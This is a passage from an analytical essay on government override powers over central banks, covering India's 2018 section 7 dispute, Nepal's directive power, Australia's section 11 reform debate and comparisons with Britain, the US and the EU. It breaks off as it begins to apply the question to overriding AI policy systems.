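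Changes in how hard the override is to use (c) make a better test, because they shouldn't affect a bank that never thinks about the clause. In the example with fixed expectations, a fall in c from 2 to 0.5 moves the bank from 2 to 2.5 per cent after a shock of 6. A British government that gained a reliable majority in both Houses could pass an order under section 19 much more easily, so the Bank of England should concede more to the government in an emergency. This is hard to test because large shocks are rare, and a new majority often brings a new Chancellor and new policies.

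The effect of repealing an override power is similarly hard to isolate. Malaysia repealed its government's power to direct the central bank in 2009, during the global financial crisis, so any change in the bank's decisions could have had many other causes.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether override clauses change what central banks decide. *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) comes closest. It uses six features of a country's economy to work out how independent its central bank should be, and compares the results with measures of actual independence in 19 industrial countries. Its theory agrees with Lohmann's reasoning on one point, that a country exposed to larger shocks should give its central bank less independence.

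Most of the 19 countries were close to the optimal level of independence, but Germany and Switzerland had too much and Australia, Norway, Sweden and Britain had too little. The study compared whole institutions rather than single clauses, so it does not show that Australia's override was too easy to use. The British result is not evidence about section 19, because in 1995 the Chancellor still set interest rates.

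The remaining evidence is testimony from people who worked with such a clause. Ian Macfarlane, Governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia from 1996 to 2006, told a Senate committee in February 2024 that senior officials talked about section 11 a lot and that it was "definitely on people's minds". Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* quotes him at length. Macfarlane and the Coalition senators all wanted to keep the clause, so none of them was a neutral witness. Still, his account is evidence that the clause was not a dead letter, because he was describing his own colleagues and had little reason to invent their conversations.

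But Macfarlane thought the clause protected the bank from governments that wanted to influence its monthly decisions. Costello and the Reserve Bank had taken the same view in a 1996 joint statement, which called the procedures "politically demanding" and said that they reinforced the bank's independence. Most private requests from a government would probably end once the Governor replied that the law has a procedure for disagreements, and that the Treasurer could use it and explain the reasons to Parliament.

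The override clause moves the bank toward what the government wants in Lohmann's model, but gives the bank a reason to refuse in Macfarlane's account. Both could happen under the same law, with the bank resisting small requests and giving way on large ones. Evidence that officials had the clause in mind can't show which effect was stronger.

Internal papers might show whether the threat of an override changed a central bank's decision. A researcher would need to compare the interest rate that the bank's staff proposed before ministers raised the possibility of an override with the rate that the board chose afterwards. If the board's rate was closer to what ministers wanted, and the economic news had not changed in between, the threat probably influenced the decision. Central banks rarely release such papers until many years later. India came close to providing a public test in 2018, when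 its government began consultations under section 7 of the Reserve Bank of India Act while openly disagreeing with the central bank.

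## What happened when India invoked section 7 in 2018

In autumn 2018 India's finance ministry wrote to the country's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), under section 7, which no government had used before. The letters began the consultation required before the government can issue a direction to the bank, and there is no sign that it went on to issue one. Within a year, though, the Governor had resigned and the government had obtained much of what it wanted.

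### Consultation and direction

Section 7(1) lets the central government give the RBI any directions it considers necessary in the public interest, "after consultation with the Governor of the Bank" (Indian Kanoon, *Section 7 in The Reserve Bank of India Act, 1934*, 1934). The wording is almost the same as in Britain's 1946 Act, and India adopted it when it nationalised the RBI soon afterwards. Section 7(2) leaves the running of the bank to a board of directors, but "subject to any such directions", so a direction would bind the board as well as the Governor.

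In 2018 the government consulted the RBI under section 7 but did not go on to issue a direction, and people still disagree about whether it "invoked" the section. A person familiar with the letters told BloombergQuint that only a direction would count and that none had been given (*Government Initiates Consultations With RBI Under Rare Provision*, 2018). A later BloombergQuint headline, *Arun Jaitley Admits Invoking Section 7 Of RBI Act*, suggests the opposite, but in that interview Jaitley, the finance minister, spoke only of "instruments of consultation" and hoped the government would never have to use the power.

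### The court case in Allahabad

The idea of using section 7 came up in a lawsuit about power stations. On 12 February 2018 the RBI had issued a circular on large borrowers that could not pay their debts. If a company owed at least 20 billion rupees (roughly $300 million) and was already in default on 1 March, its lenders had 180 days to carry out a rescue plan and, if they failed, 15 more days to start insolvency proceedings (*Independent Power Producers Association of India vs Union of India*, Allahabad High Court, 2018).

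Power companies asked the court to strike down the circular. By their own figures, their industry accounted for about 2.5 trillion of the 11 trillion rupees of bad loans at Indian banks. They blamed the bad loans on coal shortages and a lack of contracts to sell their electricity, problems that insolvency would not fix. A parliamentary committee had listed 34 power plants in trouble and warned banks against applying the RBI's guidelines mechanically, although the court noted that the committee had not known about the circular.

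The court ruled on 27 August, the day the 180 days ran out. It told the government to consider starting "the consultative process contemplated under Section 7" (as quoted by BloombergQuint) and to finish within 15 days, the same 15 days the lenders had to file insolvency cases. The Supreme Court put the matter on hold in September.

Business Standard pointed out that no government had ever given the RBI a direction on regulation or policy. After the ruling, a ministry that wanted to issue the first one could say that a court had told it to. Jha, in *HC verdict on stressed power assets aided govt on Section 7*, called the judgment "an armour" for the government. But the judgment gave the government rather weak support, since the judges had asked only for consultation about one industry's debts.

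### What the letters were about

Jha reported that the ministry sent Governor Urjit Patel three letters in the first half of October, with suggestions on a dozen issues. BloombergQuint's source dated the letters to late September at the latest. In both accounts, the ministry sent them before the quarrel became public. In the first letter, it asked for Patel's views on relief for power companies. The other letters covered much more.

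The government wanted the RBI to relax its prompt corrective action scheme, which restricts lending and expansion by banks with too little capital or too many bad loans until they recover. Eleven state-owned banks were under the scheme, and ministers thought it was depriving small firms of credit. They also wanted more cash for non-bank lenders, which had trouble borrowing after one of them, the infrastructure financier IL&FS, defaulted in September.

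As part of a wider dispute, the government wanted a larger dividend from the RBI's reserves and a payments regulator outside the RBI's control. The RBI had publicly dissented from the payments plan.

The 2018 dispute did not concern the interest rate, which a separate Monetary Policy Committee has set since 2016. Chikermane (2018) argued in *RBI versus the government* that the law protects that committee, and that an elected government may intervene in everything else the RBI does. Section 7 itself makes no such distinction, so a drafter who wants to protect interest rates should write an exception for them into the override clause.

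### The quarrel becomes public

On 26 October Viral Acharya, a deputy governor of the RBI, gave a speech in Mumbai about central bank independence. It began with Argentina, where the head of the central bank had resigned in 2010 after the government demanded some of its reserves. Acharya warned that governments that do not respect central banks will sooner or later "incur the wrath of financial markets". Chikermane thought the speech was grandstanding. But the letters were still secret, and the law gave the RBI no official way to object to them in public.

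News of the letters broke on 31 October, along with reports that Patel might resign. P. Chidambaram, a former finance minister by then in opposition, noted that the government had not needed section 7 in the crises of 1991, 1997, 2008 or 2013, and concluded that ministers must be hiding something about the economy. The finance ministry said in a statement that the RBI's autonomy, "within the framework of the RBI Act", was essential. It added that the government consulted the RBI on many issues and never made the subjects of those consultations public. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied that the government had used section 7.

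The rupee fell from about 73.7 to more than 74 to the dollar that day, but share prices rose by more than 1 per cent. Two days later Subhash Chandra Garg, the finance ministry official in charge of economic affairs, mocked Acharya on Twitter, asking "Wrath of the markets?" By then the rupee had recovered to less than 73 to the dollar, shares had gained over 4 per cent in a week, and the yield on government bonds was under 7.8 per cent.

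The jibe was weak evidence. The price of oil was falling fast, which helps the rupee because India imports most of its oil. The government had also only threatened to issue a direction, so investors' calm could not show how much issuing one would have hurt the government.

Jaitley later accused the RBI of crossing a red line by taking the dispute public, whereas the government had "by and large maintained a public silence". Silence was easier for the government, which could cite a legal power in private.

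### The board meeting and Patel's resignation

The RBI's board met for nine hours on 19 November. The government appoints all its members, and government officials on the board had already pressed for easier treatment of weak banks. If the board backed the ministry, the government would not need to issue a direction.

The meeting ended in a compromise. The board left the limits on weak banks to the RBI's own supervisory board and sent the question of reserves to an expert committee, whose members the government and the RBI would choose together. It kept the minimum capital ratio at 9 per cent, one percentage point above the international standard, but gave banks another year to build the last 0.625 percentage points of a safety buffer on top of it. A bank with 1 trillion rupees of risk-weighted loans could wait another year to add 6.25 billion rupees of capital.

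Chikermane's paper, published on 7 December, summed up the result as "the RBI relented, the government backed off". It argued that such conflicts had forced governors to resign in the twentieth century but could be settled by threats alone in the twenty-first. Patel resigned three days later, citing personal reasons.

Older cases suggest that section 7 stayed unused for so long partly because the government could get its way without a formal direction. The RBI's first governor, Osborne Smith, left in 1936 after disagreements over interest rates and other matters. Benegal Rama Rau resigned in the 1950s when Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru sided with the finance minister and wrote that the RBI was "obviously a part of the activities of the Government". In 1983 Manmohan Singh, then Governor, offered to resign during a conflict over issues that included a banking licence for the Bank of Credit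 and Commerce International. "We had to give the licence because the government forced us to", Singh said.

The rupee lost about 0.7 per cent the day after Patel resigned. Shares fell sharply that morning but ended the day slightly higher. The new governor was Shaktikanta Das, a former senior official at the finance ministry.

### Which demands the government won

| Demand | At the board meeting | Afterwards |
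|---|---|---|
| Easier limits on weak banks | Left to the RBI's supervisory board | The RBI released five state-owned banks in early 2019, some after the government had put in more capital |
| Help for small firms | Board advised a scheme to restructure loans of up to 250 million rupees | The RBI introduced it on 1 January 2019 |
| Lower capital requirements | Minimum kept at 9 per cent, last part of the buffer delayed by a year | The RBI carried out the delay |
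| Relief from the February circular | No decision | The Supreme Court struck the circular down in April 2019, and the RBI replaced it with more flexible rules |
| More money from the RBI's reserves | Sent to an expert committee | The RBI transferred 1.76 trillion rupees in August 2019 |
| A payments regulator outside the RBI | No decision | The payments board created in 2025 has the RBI's governor as its chair |

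The delay to the capital buffer is the clearest sign that the RBI accommodated the government. The RBI had planned to finish the buffer by March 2019, but it partly gave in after the government objected under threat of an override. Lohmann's model predicts this sort of concession. However, the model leaves out the RBI's board, which was full of government appointees and could have produced the same result without section 7.

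The later concessions are harder to attribute to section 7. By then the RBI had a new governor who may have agreed with the ministry anyway, and the Supreme Court struck down the circular. Section 7 could still have contributed indirectly, if the letters helped push Patel to resign.

### The government's case and the bank's

The government had the law on its side. Section 7 was not unusual, since Chikermane lists similar powers to direct the regulators of the stock market, insurance, pensions, telecommunications and food safety. He also argues that the government should have the power to decide because voters punish governments, not officials, for bad economic decisions.

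The government's economic case was reasonable too. Jaitley saw "a serious crisis of liquidity" in some sectors, and a regulator concerned mainly with the safety of banks may give too little weight to firms that cannot borrow. The RBI replied that weak banks needed to repair their balance sheets first. If they lent freely while short of capital, they could make more bad loans, and taxpayers would cover the losses.

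The government had a conflict of interest because it owned the weak banks. It could have ended the restrictions by giving the banks more capital, but it wanted the money for other things in the months before an election. Easier rules cost it nothing at first. In a speech in March 2018, after a large fraud at a state-owned bank, Patel had listed seven ways in which the RBI had less power over state-owned banks than over private ones. Chikermane, who otherwise sided with the government, agreed that these limits were real and that it was unfair to blame the RBI for them. A direction under section 7 would have let the government, as the banks' owner, overrule their regulator as well.

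The reserves raised the same conflict of interest. Jaitley asked "why do we have twice the global standards", apparently about the RBI's own capital, and added that he did not need the money for the budget deficit. In November 2018 Garg also denied press speculation that the government had asked for a transfer of 1 trillion or 3.6 trillion rupees. But in a new 2023 preface to his book *Quest for Restoring Financial Stability in India*, Acharya wrote that the government had wanted 2 to 3 trillion rupees for spending before the election, and that the RBI's refusal led to the threat of section 7.

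Of the 1.76 trillion rupees that the RBI transferred to the government in 2019, 1.23 trillion was its income for the year, and only about 0.53 trillion came from provisions that were excessive under the expert committee's formula. By that measure, the government was right that the RBI held more than it needed, but if Acharya's figures are correct, the government had asked for four to six times the excess.

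Patel's book *Overdraft* (2020) instead dates the falling-out to the middle of 2018, when the government lost its enthusiasm for forcing large defaulters into insolvency. This fits the Allahabad case, which was about the Reserve Bank's circular on those defaulters. Garg's memoir, *We Also Make Policy* (2023), gives more weight to the dispute over reserves, and describes a meeting in September 2018 at which Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared Patel to a snake sitting on a hoard of money.

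All three men were defending their own records, and each could be right about a different part of a dispute that covered a dozen subjects. None of these accounts proves that section 7 caused the resignation, but the first threat of its kind in the RBI's history probably played some part.

### What section 7 lacked

#### A trigger

The public-interest test let the ministry combine an urgent problem with several that were not urgent. A test that required a serious threat to financial stability, like the one in Britain's Financial Services Act 2012, might have covered cash for non-bank lenders after the IL&FS default. The ministry would have found it very hard to use such a test to justify a bigger dividend or a new payments regulator.

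#### Publicity

The government could threaten a direction without telling anyone what it would contain. Ministers did not have to defend a particular rule for weak banks or name a sum for the RBI to hand over, and the public had to rely on anonymous sources.

Canada's rule that directives must be published would not have solved this, because India's government issued no directive in 2018. Korea's public request for reconsideration would have worked better. A clause based on section 7 could require the government to publish any letter that formally opens consultation and the governor's reply, with the usual exception for emergency lending.

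But ministers and governors need to be able to talk frankly, and they would do so less often if every conversation could be published. The duty to publish should therefore apply only when the government cites the override power. The ministry could have raised the same dozen issues with Patel without mentioning section 7.

#### A time limit

The Allahabad court gave the government 15 days for its consultation, but section 7 sets no limit. The consultation that the ministry had begun by letter was still open when the RBI's board met in November, at least a month later. A drafter could have the consultation lapse after 30 days unless the government issues a direction, and bar the government from reopening the same question for six months.

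A time limit on the direction would have helped less than it does with interest rates. The bank can reverse a three-month rate cut afterwards, but if the government orders it to pay 2 trillion rupees into the budget, the money is gone the same day. It is safer to exclude such payments from the override power and require legislation for them.

#### A vote

In 2018 Modi's government had a majority in the lower house of Parliament but not in the upper house. If a direction had needed the approval of both houses, as under Britain's section 19, Patel would have had good reason to doubt that it would survive, and the letters would have been less frightening. The ministry would also have had to persuade people outside the government that its case was sound.

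Section 7 lets the government impose its own policy on the RBI even when the bank has done nothing wrong, without having to explain why to Parliament. This omission is odd because the same Act requires the government to give Parliament a full report when it uses section 30, which lets it remove the RBI's board from control if the bank fails to carry out its legal obligations.

### Nepal's section 106(c)

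Nepal added an override power much more recently. In *NRB losing its autonomy* (People's Review, 2026), Chiranjibi Nepal, a former governor of Nepal's central bank, Nepal Rastra Bank (NRB), says political parties jointly inserted section 106(c) into the bank's governing Act in the fiscal year 2016/17. He says the section lets the government issue directives on banking, financial and monetary matters, and calls it "a weapon" for making a governor comply or removing one who refuses.

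He also said that a government had already invoked the section in a failed attempt to remove a governor. He was probably referring to Maha Prasad Adhikari. In April 2022 the cabinet set up an inquiry into allegations that Adhikari had failed to cooperate with the government and leaked information to journalists, including about a ban on importing luxury goods. The Himalayan Times' *NRB Governor Adhikari suspended* explains that the inquiry automatically suspended him under a different provision, section 23(1). The only evidence linking the case to section 106(c) is therefore the former governor's statement, though the alleged failure to cooperate could well have included a refusal to follow directives.

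Adhikari went to the Supreme Court, which on 19 April ordered the government not to carry out the suspension (Pandey, *Nepal Rastra Bank’s autonomy restored*, 2022). Adhikari then served out the five-year term. A later government cancelled the inquiry, according to Khabarhub's *Inquiry committee against Maha Prasad formed on Janardan’s proposal voided* (2024).

The court had protected a governor before, ordering Tilak Rawal's reinstatement nine months after the government removed him in 2000, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Lawmakers want a shorter governor term. Experts fear instability in central bank* (2026). Such a ruling can take a long time, and although it keeps a governor in office, it does not settle whether the bank has to obey the next directive.

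In 2026 Nepal's government introduced a bill to amend the central bank's Act. The finance minister, Swarnim Wagle, said it would strengthen the bank's autonomy, and on 11 June the House of Representatives agreed unanimously to consider it, as The Himalayan Times reported. In September the House's Finance Committee approved a version that includes the power to issue directives. It also cuts the governor's term from five years to three, with two more years if the government is satisfied with the governor's performance.

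People's Review reports that the committee retained the directive power, while Online Khabar (2026), a Nepali news site, reports that the committee added it to the bill. Both could be right if the government's draft dropped section 106(c) and the committee restored it, which would also fit Wagle's claim about autonomy.

The shorter term makes the directive power more dangerous. A governor who receives an unwelcome directive, or even a hint of one, in the third year has to weigh resisting it against the chance of two more years in the job. Britain's single eight-year term for its Governor avoids this pressure.

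It is unclear whether the bill has become law. In mid-September it still needed the approval of both houses. On 12 October Online Khabar reported that an amendment by MPs from two parties had passed, and that it would make the central bank resemble a department of the finance ministry.

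## Whether to keep an override clause at all

A country that has never used its override clause can repeal it, narrow it or keep it as it is. Australia's government proposed repealing its clause in 2023 and offered to narrow it in August 2024. That November, Parliament kept the clause almost unchanged at the insistence of a small party that wanted the government to use it.

### What section 11 requires

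Section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act 1959 lets ministers impose their own policy by order if the Treasurer and one of the bank's boards cannot settle a disagreement. In the government's 1 March 2025 text of the Act, the board must put its side in writing before ministers can make the order. The Treasurer must then tell the board that the government "accepts responsibility" for the policy.

The declaration of responsibility is unusual. Britain and Canada publish their directions, but neither country's clause makes ministers formally accept responsibility for them. An Australian Act of 1951 already had nearly the same rules on what Parliament must receive (Federal Register of Legislation, 1951).

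Section 11 does not require an emergency, a vote in Parliament or an end date. It also sets no minimum time for the talks, so a Treasurer could have an order in force within a few days. The Treasurer then has 15 sitting days to send Parliament the order and both sides' statements. Those 15 days can span months because Parliament does not sit in most weeks of the year, so members might not see the board's objections until long after the interest rate had changed.

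### The proposal to repeal it

In November 2020 the Reserve Bank cut its interest rate to 0.10 per cent, and its Governor, Philip Lowe, said the board did not expect to raise it for at least three years. The bank first raised the rate 18 months later, and by December 2023 it was 4.35 per cent. A Parliament of Australia briefing on the bill says households' financial difficulties led to criticism of the bank. In July 2022 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, commissioned an independent review.

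The RBA Review (2023) included repeal of the override in its first recommendation. It accepted that no government had used the power, but warned that conventions can break down and that a government might use the clause, or threaten to, in a way that undermined the bank. It called for Parliament to define the bank's independence in law and leave ministers no power to override it.

The bill that Chalmers introduced in November 2023 removed the override only for monetary policy. It kept the override for the Payments System Board, which sets policy on how money moves between banks, shops and customers. The distinction makes some sense, because wage bargaining depends on expectations about monetary policy but not about the rules for card payments.

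A Senate committee held a hearing on the bill in February 2024. Its Labor chair and majority recommended passing the bill, but senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, wanted to keep section 11. In their dissent, they noted that nobody who made a submission supported the repeal. Michele Bullock, Lowe's successor as Governor, called herself "agnostic" about it.

### The case for repeal, premise by premise

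#### Credibility

The review argued that an independent bank can credibly promise low inflation. It noted that even after a pandemic and a war, investors still expected Australian inflation to come back down. In Argentina and Turkey, where governments had influenced interest rates, inflation had stayed high. The review admitted that the evidence about investors' expectations did not prove cause and effect.

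But Australia had section 11 throughout the period in which its central bank earned this trust. Peter Costello, Treasurer from 1996 to 2007, told the committee that nobody at international meetings had ever questioned the bank's independence because of the clause. Gordon de Brouwer, a member of the review panel, said yes when a senator asked whether the bank was independent even with section 11 in place. Turkey is also a poor comparison, because its president replaced three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and repealing an override clause would not prevent dismissals.

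A better version of the credibility argument concerns future governments. Suppose investors see a 2 per cent chance that some Treasurer will use section 11 in the next decade and so raise average inflation over those ten years by 3 percentage points. They would want roughly 0.06 percentage points of extra interest on a ten-year bond, which comes to $600 million a year on $1 trillion of debt. These figures are invented, but they show that even an unused clause could be expensive.

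Repeal would save the whole amount only if it stopped all of those governments. A government determined to lower rates could still try to pass a law to do so. If half of them succeeded, repeal would save $300 million.

#### Short-run politics

The review's second premise was that interest rates need protection from governments' short-run priorities. Renée Fry-McKibbin, another panel member, said the bank had to make hard decisions and needed protection from "populist politics". De Brouwer also objected to making every dispute a direct confrontation between ministers and the bank, according to *Views on the bill*, a chapter of the Australian parliamentary committee's report.

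The economist Steven Hamilton answered that section 11 requires too many public steps for a government to use it to change rates on a whim, and that it suits a "break-glass scenario". Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, thought repeal could even reduce the bank's independence, because ministers without an open procedure might privately pressure board members. The institute's *Senate Economics Legislation Committee submission on Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms)* (Grudnoff, 2024) called the repeal an error and argued that under section 11 voters at least know whom to blame for a policy the government has imposed.

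These witnesses were right about publicity but made the procedure sound harder than it is. The Treasurer and cabinet colleagues can complete most of the steps in a few days. Ministers can also apply private pressure while the clause is in force, as India's did in 2018. Section 11 protects the bank mainly by making an override embarrassing, so it gives little protection against a government that doesn't mind the publicity.

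#### Practice abroad

De Brouwer told the committee that similar countries had no comparable power. Luke Yeaman, a Treasury official, listed Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union, and said such powers were not generally seen as best practice.

The list left out Britain and Canada, which have the political systems closest to Australia's and both have override clauses. It also counted one choice twice, because Sweden belongs to the European Union and has to follow its rules on central banks. New Zealand had an override for decades under its 1989 Act. Still, the BIS survey supports Yeaman's claim that most countries manage without one.

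International practice would be a stronger argument if countries without an override had clearly done better, but the review did not show that they had. It cited *Central Bank Independence Revisited*, a paper by Ed Balls, James Howat and Anna Stansbury, in support of independence. The Australian Citizens Party, a minor party, pointed out to the committee that the paper finds the old consensus on independence, "the more, the better", inadequate now that central banks have become so powerful. The paper does defend central banks' freedom to set interest rates, but a rarely used override is compatible with that freedom.

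In 1981 the Campbell committee, an earlier Australian inquiry into the financial system, saw no need to change section 11. It thought full independence would replace political discretion with "bureaucratic" discretion. The Coalition senators complained that the 2023 review had not tried to answer this argument. Inflation targeting has since weakened the argument, because officials with a published target have less discretion than officials had in 1981.

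### The offer, the demand and the deal

Chalmers wanted the Coalition's support so that the reforms would survive a change of government. In August 2024 he offered to keep the override but limit it to "emergency circumstances and not just differences of opinion", according to AAP's *Door opens for long delayed Reserve Bank reforms*. InvestorDaily's *Chalmers offers concessions to secure bipartisan support for RBA overhaul* reported that the government would also have to meet a public interest test. These limits would have made section 11 much more like Britain's section 19.

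The two sides also disagreed about who would sit on the new board that would set interest rates. The Coalition feared that Chalmers would use the reform to replace the existing members, so he offered to transfer all of them to the new board unless they preferred otherwise. The Coalition still decided against the bill on 10 September. The next day, Chalmers told Parliament that he would not move the amendments and might have to deal with the Greens instead (Treasury, 2024).

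The Australian Greens, a left-wing party whose votes could carry the bill through the Senate, set out their terms on 23 September. In *Greens won’t support RBA reforms until Labor tells the bank to cut rates* (2024), the party demanded that the bank cut rates the next day or that Chalmers use section 11 to make it do so. Even after a cut, the party would back the bill only if it left unchanged both section 11 and the bank's power to influence commercial banks' lending.

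The Greens said they were deliberately putting the bank "in the centre of political debate, where it belongs". The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, called the demand "just crazy", according to InDaily's *Labor rejects demand to force RBA interest rate cut* (2024).

The demand had a plausible legal basis. Section 11 requires only a difference of opinion, and Chalmers had complained that interest rates were "smashing the economy". The Greens reasonably asked why a minister who believed that, and had the power to act, did nothing. On 24 September the board kept the rate at 4.35 per cent. Chalmers said in Treasury's *Press conference, Toowoomba* (2024) that he did not "second guess" the bank and that they had the same objective. If he meant it, there was no difference of opinion for section 11 to resolve.

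The demand supports the review's concern that the clause would draw the bank into party politics. Ian Macfarlane, a former Governor, wanted to keep section 11 for a "once or twice-a-century situation", and the Greens wanted it used for an ordinary rate decision. But their bargaining power came from their Senate votes rather than the clause. They would have accepted a cut by the bank itself, and could have demanded one even if section 11 had not existed. The Treasurer refused to use section 11, and the board did not give way.

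The government and the Greens reached a deal on 28 November, parliament's last sitting day of the year. The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure* reported that both powers would stay. The Greens did not get their forced rate cut, but their Treasury spokesman, Nick McKim, was "relieved" that the Treasurer would keep the power to impose one. AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* also reported that the Treasurer would keep the right to overrule the bank.

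In Treasury's *New laws to strengthen and modernise the Reserve Bank pass the Senate* (2024), Chalmers said the laws would reinforce the bank's independence and did not mention the override. The Coalition had wanted to keep section 11 but did not support the bill that kept it. The emergency limit was dropped, though it was probably the best option because it would have ruled out using section 11 for a quarter-point cut in ordinary times.

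### What the 2024 Act changed

Some summaries still describe the override as removed, including the one on the Parliament of Australia's page for the bill, *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Bill 2023* (2023). That summary describes the bill as it was first introduced. The same page records that the Senate agreed to three Greens amendments before passing the bill.

The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) repeals only subsection 11(1), which required the bank's boards to keep the government informed of their policies. A new section 11A imposes a similar duty. Subsections 11(2) to 11(7), which contain the override, are still in force. The Act's list of changes is missing item 2 and items 4 to 8, which were cut when the bill was amended.

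| Version | Can the government override interest rate decisions? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Law before the reform | Yes | Any disagreement that talks fail to settle |
| Bill of November 2023 | No | – |
| Offer of August 2024 | Yes | An emergency, and a public interest test |
| Law since 1 March 2025 | Yes | Any disagreement that talks fail to settle |

The late change left a mismatch in the Act. The new Monetary Policy Board must choose the policy that, in its opinion, best contributes to price stability and full employment. The test in section 11 is still whether that policy serves the greatest advantage of the people, which the Act no longer sets as a test for this board. A Treasurer could therefore accept that the board had done what the law requires and still override it.

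Section 11 also refers to a dispute with "one of the Boards", and the bank now has three. Read literally, the section extends the override to the new Governance Board, whose work includes policy on issuing banknotes.

Section 25AK could mislead if read alone. It provides that members of the Monetary Policy Board are not subject to direction from anyone, including the government. But it begins with "Subject to this Act", so section 11 presumably prevails. Each member can vote freely, but the board must still carry out the government's order. A drafter who wants both provisions should mention the override in the independence provision.

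### A narrow written power or none

Salib and Skinner argue in *Executive Override of Central Banks* that a narrow written override protects a central bank better than having no override. A law that specifies when ministers may intervene implies that they may not intervene at other times. It also gives a governor grounds to refuse private requests, which is the benefit Macfarlane saw in section 11.

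In the United States, the Treasury has no general power over monetary policy, although since 2010 the Federal Reserve has needed the Treasury Secretary's approval for emergency lending programmes. Presidents who wanted different interest rates have had to rely on pressure.

In January 1951 President Harry Truman called the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee to the White House. The Treasury wanted the committee to keep holding down the cost of government borrowing, as it had during the Second World War. The White House then announced that the committee had pledged its support. Members did not remember making this promise, and one of them, Marriner Eccles, gave the newspapers the committee's record of the meeting. In March the Treasury and the Federal Reserve reached an agreement that freed the bank to set its own policy.

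Under a clause like Canada's, Truman's government would have had to put its instruction in writing, and nobody could have disputed what it had told the committee to do. Richard Nixon's pressure on the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, before the 1972 election was harder to see, and the public learned much of the detail years later from White House recordings.

Britain has had nothing quite like this since 1998, which fits the thesis. But section 19 may not be the reason. The British government also sets the inflation target, so a Chancellor who wants a different policy has a lawful way to ask for one, which an American president lacks. British ministers have used softer pressure too, as in the Treasury's letter of 2013. Britain and the United States differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much a single clause matters.

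#### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

Part of the thesis has looked stronger since Trump's second term began. Without a legal way to change an interest rate, Trump publicly demanded cuts, chose a new chair and tried to dismiss a governor. None of this required him to justify a particular rate to Congress or accept responsibility for the result. The dispute over the governor also threatened the Federal Reserve's independence for much longer than a three-month override order would have.

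However, the Federal Reserve raised rates in September 2026 despite this pressure. If American law had contained Australia's section 11, Trump could have declared a difference of opinion and ordered a cut. Publicity probably would not have deterred him much, because he had already chosen to argue in public. For that decision, having no override protected the bank better than a broad one would have.

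A clause like Britain's is a closer test of what Salib and Skinner propose. Under such a clause, Trump would have had to show that extreme economic circumstances required an interest rate cut, and then win votes in both houses of Congress within weeks. This might have been possible because his party controlled both houses, but some of its members would have had to defend a claim of emergency that they could easily have avoided. A refusal by Congress would have strengthened the Federal Reserve.

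It is less clear that such a clause would have stopped the other pressure. An override lasts for months, whereas a new governor can vote on interest rates for years, so a president who wants lasting control has good reason to pursue appointments and dismissals anyway. The events of 2025 and 2026 show that a government without a legal override will look for other methods, but not that having one would stop it from looking. A country that adopts a narrow override to protect the bank therefore also needs strong rules on dismissal.

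### Changing the law in the middle of a quarrel

The BIS argues more modestly that a public override can avoid a change to the bank's statute when the government and the bank are deadlocked. An order replaces one policy, and the bank's ordinary powers return when it ends, whereas a new statute applies to every later decision until another parliament changes it.

Several Australian witnesses made the same argument from experience. Macfarlane expected that without section 11 a government in a crisis would pass "hastily put together legislation". Costello added that a replacement might not include the existing duty to put both sides' positions before Parliament. Bullock was not sure what the legal position would be if the bank and the government could not agree. The bank's General Counsel, Catherine Parr, said the government would have to decide whether the matter was serious enough to legislate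 to impose an outcome, change the bank's powers or create a new procedure.

De Brouwer's best argument for repeal was that Parliament should make this decision instead of ministers. Australian governments often lack a majority in the Senate, so a law would usually need support from other parties, whereas an order under section 11 does not. Needing that support is a real check on a government, but the reform bill took exactly a year to pass, which is a long time to wait if the bank is making a disastrous mistake.

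Under Britain's clause, there is no need to choose between the two, because Parliament votes after the order has taken effect. Australia could have added a similar vote to section 11 and answered de Brouwer's objection without repealing anything.

The BIS argument applies only when a government wants to win one dispute and leave the bank otherwise intact. A government that wants permanent control can use the override and change the law as well. Nepal's 2026 bill, for example, combined a power to issue directives with a shorter term for the governor.

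### The European Union's ban on instructions

The European Union chose to prohibit overrides. Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the European Central Bank and the national central banks to "seek or take instructions" from governments or EU institutions, and governments promise not to try to influence them. The Netherlands had to give up its finance minister's power to direct the Dutch central bank before it adopted the euro. Britain could keep section 19 while it was an EU member only because its opt-out from the euro also exempted it from the ban on instructions.

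The ban suits a currency that 21 countries share. In Australia, one Treasurer can accept responsibility for an interest rate. In the euro area, a government with high unemployment might want a cut in the same month that another wants a rise, and neither country's voters could hold the other's ministers to account. The bank's independence is also unusually credible because the treaty is so hard to change.

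The drawback of having no override clause is that no elected government can correct the bank's mistakes. The European Central Bank raised interest rates in April and July 2011, as the euro area's debt crisis was getting worse. It reversed both rises by the end of the year, under a new president. Finance ministers who thought the rises were wrong could say so, at the risk of breaking their promise not to influence the bank, but they could not stop the rises.

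Disputes can still arise in ways nobody planned for. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the European Central Bank (ECB) had not shown that one of its bond-buying programmes was proportionate. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed this within three months. The ECB supplied documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases went on.

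## How overriding an AI policy system differs from overriding a central bank

An AI policy system is an AI system with delegated authority to make public policy decisions, or one whose recommendations officials normally follow. A government may want to override such a system for the same reasons it may want to override a central bank. The system may have made a mistake, or it may be pursuing its goal in a way that causes more harm than voters will accept. But an override clause for a central bank relies on assumptions its drafters never had to write down, such as that a governor who received a lawful order would obey it or resign.

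### Which systems decide and which advise

On many English motorways, software reads traffic sensors and sets a legally binding speed limit without human approval. The software is primitive by 2026 standards, but the limit it sets applies unless a human operator changes it.

Albania went further, at least nominally, when its Prime Minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement in September 2025. He said that decisions on government contracts would gradually move to it. The decree on the new government made Rama responsible for the system, so a politician could still be held accountable for it.

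Officially, other systems only advise. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, began a trial in six states in which contractors use AI to check whether certain treatments are justified before patients receive them. The rules require a licensed clinician to decide any refusal.

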